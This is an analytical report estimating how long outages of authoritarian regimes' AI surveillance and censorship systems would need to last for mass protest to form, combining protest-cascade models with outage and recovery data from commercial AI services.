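# How long an outage of a regime's AI systems must last before mass protest can form

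## What an AI coercion outage is and what has to be timed

An AI coercion outage is a period in which the AI systems a regime uses for surveillance, censorship and policing stop working, or work badly, at the same time. The failure of one camera network in one city would not qualify. Authoritarian governments rely on police, informers and censors to stop opponents from organizing, and some now give part of that work to software that recognizes faces in a crowd, scores people for political risk, or deletes posts before many people have read them.

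The question is how long such an outage must last before mass mobilization can happen. Mass mobilization here means protest or strikes so large that the regime cannot punish most participants. This definition sets no fixed headcount because the size needed depends on how many people a regime can find and punish, and AI can raise that number. The window is the part of an outage when protest can grow to that size before control returns. Some outages will have no window, because engineers restore the systems quickly or because the public never hears of the failure.

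### Where the question comes from

Even a dictator needs soldiers to obey, clerks to process orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that AI could remove this limit. If AI could do those jobs as well as people do, the whole workforce could be loyal to one person. That ruler would no longer have to keep anyone's support, and strikes might stop working, since AI could replace the strikers.

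But a ruler who replaces soldiers and clerks with software then depends on that software, which can stop working within a minute, as a whole army would not. If it does, there may be no human soldiers or clerks left to call back. In the extreme version of Forethought's scenario, an outage would halt production as well as policing, so it would have the effect of a strike.

That version assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategic planning and public administration, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that this was far beyond existing AI. None of the regimes described below polices its people with such systems, so we first need to establish what AI does for them now.

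### Watching, sorting and acting

AI does three jobs for a coercive state. It monitors people by turning camera footage, calls and messages into data that officers can search. It flags particular people and posts as dangerous. It also acts against them by sending out police, blocking accounts or messages, or, in the scenarios that worry Forethought, using force on its own.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems from countries as different as the US and China, and two of them illustrate the first two jobs. Sfera, a payment system in the Moscow Metro that recognizes passengers' faces, illustrates watching. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026), a summary of the study, reports that police have used Sfera to identify people who joined earlier anti-government protests and to arrest them before planned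 new ones. If the recognition software stopped, the cameras could still record, and the footage could be searched later. *AI in an iron grip*, a survey of several dictatorships by the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, describes how Belarusian security services ran software over footage of the 2020 and 2021 protest marches and sent people to prison years after they had marched. A person who protests during an outage may therefore still be exposed to retrospective identification (the tracing of protesters afterwards from stored video, phone records or messages).

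The sorting example is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP, which police in Xinjiang use to pool data on residents and pick out supposed security threats, most of all among Uyghurs. Censorship also involves sorting. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that Chinese platforms' AI scans huge volumes of material and deletes banned items within seconds. It also concluded, from more than 100 job advertisements for online censors, that the platforms still need human reviewers for political and cultural judgment. The Insider describes a smaller role for humans, as supervisors who train the systems and decide the hardest political cases. On either account, some people who know how to censor would still be working when the software failed, but they would have far more to read than they could manage. Lists of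 people already flagged would also survive.

Iran is the clearest case of an AI system acting against people. The Insider reports that cameras linked to the national biometric passport database identify women without headscarves, after which the system issues fines, blocks bank accounts and sends court summonses with no direct police involvement. An outage would stop the automatic fines, but officers could still make arrests. In China, too, people carry out the arrests. A Ministry of Public Security newspaper boasted in 2020 that Hangzhou's police platform had matched a man on the street to a known fugitive and alerted officers, who arrested him within 17 minutes.

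### Total stops, partial stops and silent failures

In a total stop, all three jobs stop everywhere. In a partial stop, some systems go down, or all of them go down in some places, and the regime can move people and attention to the gap. In a silent failure, the system keeps running and the screens look normal, but the judgments are wrong.

In Xinjiang, Ryan and colleagues write, early versions of IJOP had glitches that misidentified some people or wrongly marked them as high risk, and police had orders to follow the platform without question. Nobody tries to repair a system that everyone must treat as correct. But these errors gave opponents no opportunity to act, because the people affected experienced them as more repression. A silent failure helps protesters only when the software misses people it used to catch, and then protesters are about as unlikely to notice as the police.

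Separate systems can fail together because they share parts. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for cases where many decision-makers rely on the same scoring rule or underlying model, so their mistakes coincide instead of cancelling out. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the idea to work by Kleinberg and Raghavan in 2021 and to a 2022 study by Bommasani and colleagues, which measured how systems built on shared components exclude the same individuals. China's police have been moving in this direction. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that its "City Brain", a platform that pools data from across the city, had integrated the language model DeepSeek-R1, and many local public security bureaus made similar announcements that year. A blind spot in that model could appear in all of their systems at once.

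Buying from different companies may help less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Part of that correlation comes from how the study measured error. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would score 1, because the real outcomes are the same for both. The study also measured only shared mistakes, which are silent failures, so it gives little evidence about whether systems would stop working at the same time. Two police bureaus that run their own copies of DeepSeek on their own machines would have the same blind spots, but a power cut at one would not stop the other. For both to stop at once, they would have to share something else, such as a cloud provider, a network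 or a faulty update.

### How much present regimes depend on AI

On the available evidence, Russia's coercion depends on AI less than the Forethought scenario requires. The Insider reports that as of May 2026 only about 7 percent of Russia's 15 million video cameras were connected to AI, so if all of that AI failed tomorrow, some 14 million cameras would work as before. Russia's security service, the FSB, has also already had to manage without a system it wanted. It commissioned Pauk ("spider") to read the media, pick out opposition figures and forecast protest, but the contractor never got it to work, and duty officers kept using the collection tools they already had.

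China is the harder test because it has built more of these systems than any other country. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026), an assessment for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), describes AI as one layer in a stack that includes biometric databases, internet filtering, device tracking and payment systems, many of which predate recent machine learning. The stack rests on neighborhood committees, local party officials, community police stations and informants. The party is adding to this human layer. Freedom House's *The CCP is Trying—and Failing—to Extinguish Defiance among Chinese Citizens* (September 2026) mentions new directives to strengthen community surveillance. These people, together with older software and reserve systems, are the regime's fallback. A later section covers how well they can replace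 the AI.

Carrozza and colleagues also argue that dissent in China has kept rising while digital control has deepened. Their source is the China Dissent Monitor, a count of protests that the American organization Freedom House has kept since June 2022 from news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* (2026) recorded 5,343 events in 2025, up 44 percent from 3,704 the year before. The count then fell to 846 events for April to June 2026, 45 percent below the same months of 2025, according to Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026). A news report on the monitor's next issue, *中國「異見」遍地開花！* (吳, 2026), gives 948 events for July to September, down 33 percent from a year earlier.

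Freedom House attributes much of the fall to a censorship campaign that began in February 2026, after which protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by an estimated 50 percent. That is plausible, but if censorship can change the count that much, then the count tracks visible protest, and the earlier rise is weaker evidence about what people were doing in the streets. The count is still useful as a minimum. Even in a year of heavy censorship, Freedom House found more than 800 protests a quarter in the most closely watched country in the world.

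Most of these protests are local, however. Labor protesters, including workers seeking unpaid wages, led 44 percent of the events in the third quarter of 2026, and homeowners led another 27 percent. A state can tolerate many disputes over wages and property fees while stopping anything that threatens to become national, so these numbers cannot show that its AI fails to prevent mass protest.

Another argument for partial dependence is that people must check AI's predictions. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes the "autocrat's calibration dilemma." Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a cutoff. A low cutoff flags innocent people (false positives), which causes anger and overwhelms the police with alerts, while a high one misses real opponents (false negatives). Better software does not remove this choice,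 because real opponents are rare. In the article's example, a system is 99 percent accurate and one person in 10,000 is a real threat. Among a million people, it would catch 99 of the 100 threats but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so roughly one flag in a hundred would be right. Someone then has to check the flags, and the regime loses the speed that made AI attractive. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the problem to last, also because people change their behavior once they learn what the software looks for and local officials falsify data to please their superiors.

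If that is right, an outage hurts a regime less than it seems to, since the sorting was never very good. But the argument is about finding unknown dissidents in a quiet population, and it is weaker once people gather. Nearly everyone on camera in a square full of protesters is a protester, so the rare-events arithmetic no longer applies. Anastasopoulos and Lian also accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone already on file. After the arrest of Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem Imamoglu, set off protests, Turkey's security services compared street footage with social media profiles. The Insider credits the method with helping them detain about 2,000 protesters and journalists. So AI may be most useful to a regime during protests, which is when an outage would matter.

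Iran in January 2026 again points the other way. Millions protested across all 31 provinces despite the cameras, and in Anastasopoulos and Lian's account the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, with a death toll that may have passed 30,000. An AI outage probably would not have changed that outcome, because the killing did not depend on AI.

### Two clocks

Two processes have to be timed from the moment the systems fail. The regime's operators have to notice the failure, work out its cause and restore service. Restoration time runs from the start of the failure until the system again does all of its job, or the most important parts of it. Partial restoration counts because a regime that gets its cameras back in the capital's main squares may not care about the suburbs for another week. Meanwhile, opponents have to notice that control has lapsed, tell each other,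 assemble, and grow to the size at which most of them are safe from punishment. A group's detection lag is the time between the start of the outage and the moment that group notices it.

The regime can usually detect an outage more easily than the public can. A crashed server shows up on an operator's screen, while people outside see only weak, indirect signs, such as a forbidden post that stays up. When Freedom House checked 2,970 Douyin posts about protest from the second half of 2025, it found that two-thirds were gone. About a third had stayed up while the censors were working, so one surviving post is almost no evidence of an outage. Fear also persists after the systems fail. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", in which people censor themselves because somebody might be watching, whether or not anybody is. Such obedience, which this report calls residual deterrence,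 can continue throughout an outage that nobody has heard about.

The clocks also affect each other. Any police officer can see a growing crowd, so protest can alert a regime to a silent failure that its engineers missed. The size of the crowd when the AI systems come back also matters a great deal. If the crowd is already too big to punish, restoration comes too late, but if it is still small, the people who came out first are the easiest to find. The next section covers models of protest, which allow a more exact comparison.

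No study has compared these two clocks in a real AI coercion outage, so all the evidence is by analogy. Evidence on the regime's clock comes from records of how long other failed digital systems took to restore, and from governments that policed with people and older tools. Evidence on the opponents' clock comes from mathematical models of how protest spreads, the dates of past protests and general strikes, and research on whether people can tell that monitoring has lapsed. Power blackouts and internet shutdowns are relevant to both because they interrupt services that the public and the police use, although a government that orders a shutdown knows about it before anyone else does. Past protests are a biased guide, and the bias is hard to correct for. Those crowds mostly formed while the regime's ordinary controls were running, so people might move faster during a lapse. Many of them also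 had a grievance or a date that everyone already knew, which an outage does not provide.

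## What models of protest say about timing

Protest is most dangerous for the first people who try it, so most people wait to see what others do. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, turned this into a simple model of riots and meant it to cover strikes too. Each person has a threshold, the number of others they must see taking part before they join.

Granovetter's example has 100 people in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. In a cascade like this, each group that joins brings in people with higher thresholds. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the window still breaks, but nobody will join a single rioter, so the riot ends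 there. A newspaper would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

Let r(t) be the share of people who have joined by round t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and growth stops when F(r) = r. The rounds have no fixed length. The full cascade in the example takes 100 rounds, or an hour and forty minutes if each round lasts a minute and more than three months if each lasts a day.

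### What a small drop in fear can do

If people believe that monitoring has lapsed, joining looks safer and their thresholds fall. Suppose everyone in the second crowd, which stopped at a single rioter, now needs one fewer companion. Two people then have a threshold of 1 and join the window-breaker, and all 100 are rioting after 51 rounds. The same change would cut the first crowd's cascade from 100 rounds to 50. A slight fall in fear can therefore start a cascade or speed up one that would have happened anyway.

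A lapse in monitoring can also bring out almost no one. Granovetter modeled crowds of 100 in which each person joins a riot once enough others have, with these thresholds following a bell curve around an average of 25. When the standard deviation was below about 12.2, the riot stopped at six people or fewer. Just above that value, nearly everyone joined. The average threshold in a city would therefore not be enough to predict whether a lapse would bring out six people in a hundred or nearly all of them.

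Luck matters too, because each crowd is a sample of the city. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city with evenly spread thresholds, 37 percent of them will have no one willing to start a riot and another 14 percent will stop at one rioter. A longer outage allows more attempts, so its length matters regardless of how fast any one crowd grows. In another of Granovetter's examples, each gathering has a 10 percent chance of becoming a large riot, so the chance of no large riot falls from 90 percent after one gathering to 35 percent after ten.

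The model is fragile partly because it treats thresholds as exact. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) gave people a probability of joining that rises smoothly as the crowd approaches their threshold. At one noise level they used, a person who wants two companions and sees only one will join about 45 percent of the time, so a single missing person no longer stops the crowd. They also found that chance can produce a first mover where there was none, and that these effects grow with the size of the group. This version is probably the better guide for a large city during an outage.

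Both versions let everyone see everyone else, which no one in a city can do. (Navid Hassanpour's network model, which the section on internet shutdowns covers, deals with people who see only their neighbors.)

### What people know about each other

Under a dictatorship, people often cannot tell who would join them in a protest. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) uses this to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone, including some of their leaders. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study judged his position very secure. The following spring, Ayatollah Khomeini was predicting the Shah's fall in public but told close associates that the Shah would survive.

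Kuran argues that people who dislike a government hide it while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. In his model, each person publicly backs either the government or the opposition, based on how uncomfortable it is to lie about their own view and how others will reward or punish the choice. Those rewards and punishments depend on how many people each side seems to have. As the opposition appears to grow, people with milder private objections find it worthwhile to switch, which makes it look larger still. His later article on Eastern Europe in 1989, *Now out of Never*, argues that opposition there was ready to grow explosively once enough people lost their fear.

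When AI surveillance fails, people risk less punishment for speaking out, but they still do not know what their neighbors think. A failure of censorship could therefore matter more than a failure of cameras, because it would let people read each other's complaints. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?*, a computer simulation of Kuran's theory, gives this some support, since the chance of a cascade in the simulation depends on how much citizens know about the state of the whole society.

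Crowds supply the same kind of information. Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* studies 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany, between 1989 and 1991, and argues that they revealed hidden facts about the regime to the public. In her theory, turnout has to exceed what people expected, and moderates count for more than extremists, who would have come anyway. According to Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997), the first wave ran for thirteen Mondays from September 25, 1989, and peaked at more than 300,000 people on November 6, a few days before the Berlin Wall fell.

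The demonstrations were weekly, so people learned the size of the crowd once every seven days. A five-day outage would have included at most one demonstration, and control would have returned before a second crowd could respond to the first.

An outage also changes what people can infer from a crowd. If everyone knows that the cameras are off, protest takes less courage, so a crowd of 1,000 is weaker evidence of anger. If only a few people know, everyone else will see the same 1,000 as unusually brave, so an outage known only to organizers could make their first crowd more persuasive. This follows from Lohmann's reasoning, although she did not study outages.

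Lower risk alone may not bring anyone out, however. Lohmann gives an example with ten people, in which a revolt succeeds if at least three take part. Success is worth 1 to everybody, and joining carries a private loss of between 0 and 1 for each person. Three sets of expectations are self-consistent. In the first, everyone stays home and the revolt never succeeds. In the second, each person joins with a probability of about 3.6 percent, and the revolt succeeds about 0.5 percent of the time. In the third, each joins with a probability of about 28 percent, and it succeeds about 57 percent of the time. Only the expectations differ between the three cases. Reducing the losses from joining would not remove the first outcome, because a person who expects nobody else to come still gains nothing by going alone.

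For a protest to form, people's expectations have to change together, and private knowledge often cannot make that happen. The game theorist Michael Chwe illustrated this around 2000 with four people who will each protest only if at least three do. They are arranged in a square, and each person knows that the two neighbors are willing but knows nothing about the person opposite. Each therefore knows of three willing people, counting themselves, but nobody protests because nobody can be sure that a neighbor also knows of three. If three of the four instead all know that the others are willing, those three will protest.

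The members of the triangle have common knowledge, meaning that they know a fact, know that the others know it, and know that the others know they know it. If a million people each notice, alone at home, that a banned post has stayed online, they do not have common knowledge of it. They would get it from something that they all know the others are seeing too, such as a crowd in the main square or a report on a channel that everyone watches.

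### When an attempt fails

People who fail to topple a regime can try again, and they will have learned something from the failure. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) models this for revolutions, currency crises and bank runs. The regime falls when the share of people attacking it reaches its strength, θ. Nobody knows θ exactly, but each person has a private estimate that improves with time. A person who joins an attack gains 1 − c if it succeeds and loses c if it fails, so they join only if the chance of success seems to be at least c.

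When an attack fails, everyone learns that the regime is stronger than the attackers hoped. A large failed attack can begin a calm phase, when no further attack is possible until people have gathered enough new information. The slower that information arrives, the longer the calm lasts. A phase of distress can follow, when an attack is possible but not certain. The regime's strength may then determine whether it eventually falls, but not when.

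Angeletos and colleagues also add temporary shocks that everyone can observe. For one period, a bad shock reduces the number of attackers needed to bring down the regime. It can end a calm phase, and a severe enough one makes an attack inevitable, because some people would then attack whatever they expected others to do. An outage of the regime's AI coercion systems would be a shock of this type if the whole country knew about it, but an outage that nobody noticed would not affect anyone's decision.

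Protesting early may also be risky in this model. If a protest fails during a known outage, people learn that the regime could survive even while weakened, which discourages them more than seeing it survive at full strength. The calm that follows might outlast the outage. But the model's periods, like Granovetter's rounds, don't correspond to any length of time, and a person's past actions don't affect later payoffs, so the model leaves out the risk of being punished later for protesting.

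### Regimes that act before the crowd forms

So far this section has assumed that the regime waits for people to come out, but many regimes act earlier. In March 2011 Zimbabwean authorities heard of a planned opposition march, sent out riot police and arrested organizers, and no march took place. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2025) calls this prevention, as opposed to suppression, which means beating or arresting people who have already turned out.

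In their model, an opposition with a grievance can announce a protest publicly, which takes no effort, or plan it secretly, which takes effort but is harder to detect. The regime estimates the probability of protest from clues, some of them gathered through digital surveillance. It blocks the protest, for example by closing squares or posting police, whenever that probability exceeds ρ/L, where ρ is what it loses by blocking and L is what it expects to lose from a protest. If blocking would lose it a tenth as much as a protest would, the regime blocks whenever it puts the chance above 10 percent. The protests that occur are then ones it considered unlikely, so prevention makes protest less predictable. After the failed march, the Zimbabwean political scientist John Makumbe predicted that protest would come and that "the state structure will be caught napping."

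Andirin and colleagues turned this result into a monthly measure of prevention. They used security alerts that Crisis24, a risk management firm, issued from 2010 to 2019 to warn clients of coming disruption. A country scored as not preventive in months when the alerts flagged a protest in advance, since the regime had evidently let a foreseeable protest go ahead, and as preventive in months when they flagged none. The measure tracked known episodes of martial law and emergency rule, and it stayed high where repression continued after the emergency had formally ended.

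Months with no protest score as preventive, but months with protest often did too, so the measure is not just a count of quiet months. The comparison is still better evidence for the measure than for the theory, because the measure is based on the assumption that prevention makes protest unpredictable.

During an outage the regime would lose many of its clues, and secret plans would be more likely to survive. But a regime that knows it has lost those clues can still act on its general sense of how likely protest is. If it puts that likelihood above the cutoff, it will close every square in the capital, which takes barriers and police but no AI. Opponents would therefore gain most from an outage that the regime had not noticed.

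Protesters would also have to trade speed against secrecy. A public announcement is the quickest way to create common knowledge, but the police can read it too. A secret plan avoids this but spreads more slowly.

### The timing condition

Putting these pieces together gives a condition for a window to exist:

**outage length > detection lag + time to common knowledge + growth time**

Here, outage length is how long the regime takes to restore its AI systems, detection lag is how long its opponents take to notice the outage, and growth time is how long the crowd takes to become too large to punish.

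To compare the terms with invented numbers, suppose that 500 people start protesting and that 100,000 would be too many to punish. The crowd must then grow 200-fold, or double about 7.6 times (log₂ 200). Suppose also that detecting the outage and making it common knowledge takes 12 hours in total.

| Invented doubling time | Growth from 500 to 100,000 | Outage needed, including the 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
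| 3 hours | 23 hours | 35 hours |
| 12 hours | 3.8 days | 4.3 days |
| 1 day | 7.6 days | 8.1 days |

If the systems came back after 24 hours, the fastest-growing of these crowds would have reached 8,000 people and the slowest about 700, and neither would be safe.

Early detection helps a fast crowd much more than a slow one. Cutting the detection time from 12 hours to 2 would shorten the required outage from 35 hours to 25 in the top row, but would barely change the eight days in the bottom row. A slow movement gains more from starting with 5,000 people instead of 500, because it would need 3.3 fewer doublings, saving more than three days at one doubling a day.

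Steady doubling is a simplifying assumption that the models above do not predict. Granovetter's first crowd grows by only one person each round. A crowd that doubled every three hours would also have to keep doubling through the night. But adding the terms may overstate the total, because the crowd spreads news of the outage as it grows. Actual speeds are in the section on how fast protests have formed.

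### The risk of being identified later

The condition treats people as safe once the crowd is large enough, but police can still arrest them weeks later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a protester normally has a 0.30 chance of being caught during the protest, and that anyone who gets away has a 0.20 chance of being identified later. The chance of escaping both is 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, so the total risk is 0.44.

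If an outage cuts the live risk from 0.30 to 0.05 while the later risk stays at 0.20, the chance of escaping both becomes 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, and the total risk is 0.24. The live risk has fallen by five-sixths, but the total by less than half. A person who thinks ahead will respond to the total, so joining thresholds will fall less than the drop in live risk alone would suggest, and the crowd will grow more slowly. A person who has not heard about the outage will still act as if the total risk were 0.44, which is a case of residual deterrence.

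The result depends heavily on whether the cameras keep recording. If the outage also destroyed most of the evidence and cut the later risk to 0.05, the total would drop to about 0.10. Large numbers may also protect people less than Granovetter assumed. He reasoned that each rioter's chance of arrest falls as the riot grows, which makes sense when officers make arrests on the street. But software can search footage of 100,000 faces afterward, so the limit becomes how many people the courts and prisons can handle. The section on what a regime can do without its AI covers cases of later identification.

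### What the models leave out

These models rarely specify hours or days. They can show that a crowd will grow, stall or wait for news, but the length of each round has to be estimated from other evidence. Most also assume the regime is fairly passive once people are on the street, whereas a real government would be calling in its fallback forces while its engineers worked to restore the AI systems.

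A harder problem is that nobody can observe joining thresholds before people act, and Granovetter acknowledged that measuring them is difficult. He thought a person's threshold depends on the situation, so it can differ from one riot to the next and can change during a riot if a large police force arrives. An opinion poll would not reveal thresholds in a country where people also hide their views from pollsters.

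Granovetter reports a test of the threshold model among women adopting family planning, who did not risk prison as protesters might. David Dozier had records of the month in which women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. He worked out thresholds from the order of adoption in 18 villages, linked them to the women's characteristics, and used the result to predict adoption in the other five. When those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, the model predicted far better than standard methods, but below that level it did worse. Some of these characteristics could not have been measured before the adoptions began.

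## How long failed digital systems take to restore

Regimes do not publish repair logs for their surveillance and censorship systems, so the nearest evidence is how long other digital systems have taken to restore. Most of it comes from outage notices that companies post for their commercial AI services. The rest comes from a faulty security update that crashed computers around the world in 2024 and a fire that took much of South Korea's government offline in 2025. In these records, the length of an outage depends mostly on its cause. Engineers usually undo a software or routing fault within hours, while repairing machines one by one takes days and replacing burned hardware can take months.

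A system can also count as restored at several different moments. *Terminology for Reporting Output Behavior Incidents in Large Language Model Services* (Gaikwad, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, distinguishes three. Mitigation is when a change has reduced the harm to users without removing the cause, recovery is when the system behaves as its operator intends, and reversion is when the operator has removed every temporary fix. The draft contains no measurements. But police can use a patched-up system, so the opportunity for protest may end at mitigation, well before engineers finish the repair.

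### Software and routing faults

On June 23, 2026, requests to several of Anthropic's Claude models began to fail at 14:08 UTC. The company posted its first notice 11 minutes later, according to Anthropic's *Elevated error rate across multiple models* (2026). It had found the cause by 14:25 and put a fix in place by 14:53. Errors continued until 15:33, and Anthropic closed the incident at 16:44, according to a monitoring site's copy of the later updates (IsDown's *Elevated error rate across multiple models* (2026)). The outage lasted 85 minutes, but measuring from the first notice to the last would give 145.

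A week earlier, service had come back in two steps. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) reports that about 10 percent of requests to all Sonnet and Opus models failed for 37 minutes. One model, Opus 4.8, then kept failing at that rate for another 80 minutes. Because most requests still succeeded, a police force using these models would have had to repeat some searches but could otherwise have carried on.

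AI services from separate companies can fail at the same time. On September 3, 2026, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, both began reporting problems shortly after 9:25 a.m. Eastern time, and OpenAI followed at 10:43. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' timelines and found that the three services' problems overlapped for 93 minutes. Grok's outage was the longest, at 3 hours and 37 minutes. OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic blamed its infrastructure, and SpaceXAI reported an outage at its computing center in Memphis. Nobody has established a common cause. An organization that kept one of the three services as a backup for another would have been without both for an hour and a half.

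*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 500 incidents across eight services, using notices that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI published up to August 2024. The median time to resolve an incident ranged from 46 to 79 minutes across the services. Each company resolved more than 90 percent of its incidents within 10 hours, but between 6 and 8 percent lasted over a day.

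The services were probably not completely down throughout those day-long incidents. The same study calculated how much of each day every service was available, counting a minute of partial outage as 30 percent of a minute of full outage. DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, had the worst day of any of the eight services, losing the equivalent of 6.2 hours. A service that was completely down for more than 24 hours would have lost at least 12 hours on one of the days. An ordinary software fault would therefore end long before the 35 hours that even the fastest crowd in the previous section's invented table needed.

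Operators of these services notice a sudden failure quickly. Complaints about ChatGPT rose abnormally around 17:30 on April 10, 2024, and OpenAI began investigating at 17:56. Its engineers then took 2 hours and 43 minutes to find the fault, but only 10 minutes to apply a fix and 7 more to confirm that it worked.

Chu and colleagues found that companies spent an average of 0.84 hours investigating a failure, 1.40 hours repairing it and 1.58 hours checking the repair, although few notices recorded every stage. Users may already have service while engineers are checking, so the official times probably overstate how long a regime would wait for a usable system.

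Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between outages at different companies and suggested using one company's service as a backup for another's. But in their data, ChatGPT had outages on 7 of the 29 days when Claude did. At its usual rate of about one day in nine, it would have had outages on about 3 of them. The difference could be chance, but it is a reason not to treat September 3 as a complete anomaly.

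Serious disruptions have become more frequent since then. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, the company Ookla counted the days on which US users' complaints about an AI app exceeded ten times that app's median. Across four major apps, the count rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. But frequent short outages do not add up to a long one, because protesters have to start again each time control returns.

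### Whether the government version fails too

Claude for Government, a separate Anthropic product, seems to have stayed up during the June 23 outage. On its own status page, Anthropic did not list the product among those affected. On August 26, the same page showed 100 percent uptime for Claude for Government over the previous 90 days, which include the June outage, and 99.36 percent for the public site, claude.ai, or nearly 14 hours of downtime (Anthropic 2026).

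The government version of Claude was less well protected in February. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), a fault on February 23 affected it along with the public products, and error rates returned to normal about 90 minutes after the first notice. Two days later, a second Anthropic notice with the same title listed it in a 22-minute incident. IsDown's *Claude for Government not loading* (2026) records a 32-minute failure of the government product itself that same day. On February 27, Anthropic's *Sonnet 4.6 elevated error rate* (2026) listed it in an 11-minute incident.

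Anthropic may have isolated the government version better between February and June, or the June fault may have been in a part the two versions did not share. A regime that buys a special version of a public service therefore gets some protection, but both versions could still fail at once.

### What Microsoft's internal records add

Public notices contain only what companies choose to disclose. Microsoft researchers have twice studied the company's internal incident records, and AI looks harder to repair in those records.

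*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of thousands of AI incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services. The AI incidents took about 72 percent longer to mitigate on average (1.12 time units, compared with 0.65). Microsoft hid the real unit, so the study doesn't show how many hours mitigation took.

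One likely reason for the difference is that AI failures are harder to diagnose, since a model can produce gibberish because of a worn-out chip, a wrong setting, a code bug or a customer's mistake. Another likely reason is that automatic monitors catch a smaller share of them. Engineers or customers first reported 38.3 percent of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7 percent for other services, and Microsoft's engineers took longer to deal with incidents that people reported than with those that monitors caught.

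Chen and colleagues also manually sorted a smaller set of severe AI incidents by what caused them and what ended them. Code bugs caused 21.5 percent, but engineers fixed code in only 7.6 percent. In 15.2 percent, they rolled the software back to an earlier version that worked. Another 19.7 percent went away without a fix, for example because the software kept retrying until it succeeded. A regime whose systems failed after a bad update could also roll them back without first understanding the bug.

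All these incidents come from one company, and nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the gap between AI and other services may have narrowed since. The second study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), examined 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025. Automatic systems had caught about 74 percent of them before any customer complained. This gives some support to the idea that the gap has narrowed, but the study covers only severe incidents, so the two studies aren't directly comparable.

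Repairs were still slow, with a quarter of the incidents taking longer than about 32 hours to mitigate in April and about 49 hours in May. These times seem inconsistent with the median of about an hour in the public notices. The reason may be that 96 percent of the incidents affected a single endpoint, one of the many addresses through which customers reach a model. Most customers would not have noticed, and in 48 percent of cases the engineers only watched. When they did act, sending requests to healthy machines or restarting faulty ones worked faster than writing an emergency fix.

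Two days would be a long outage for a city whose police relied on one copy of a model and had nowhere else to send the work, but it would still be only a partial stop. The study does not show how long a company-wide failure would last, because it excluded incidents in the two most severe grades on Microsoft's scale.

### Failures that nobody notices

In the longest AI failures on record, the service kept running. A bug lowered the quality of some answers from Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, 2025, and another affected Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) shows that the company opened an incident only in September and that user reports helped it find the bugs. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem had at first looked like normal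 variation. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that an earlier bug had affected two Opus models for 56.5 hours.

Something similar happened in spring 2026 to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4 the company reduced how much the model reasons by default. It announced the change and reversed it on April 7 because users disliked it, so this was a bad decision and not a hidden fault.
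- From March 26 to April 10, a bug made the tool keep discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.
- From April 16 to April 20, an instruction to write shorter answers made the tool worse at coding. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop on one of them.

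According to Gaikwad, such failures last because a service that gives bad answers still reports success, so somebody outside the failing part has to notice, and a small change is visible only across many answers. Operators often cannot work out afterwards when the trouble began because they have not kept the data for long enough.

A regime would probably take longer than Anthropic did to notice a fault in its AI systems. Anthropic's customers complained when they got bad answers, but a dissident whom the cameras no longer recognize has no reason to report the fault, and neither do police who have orders to trust the system, as in Xinjiang.

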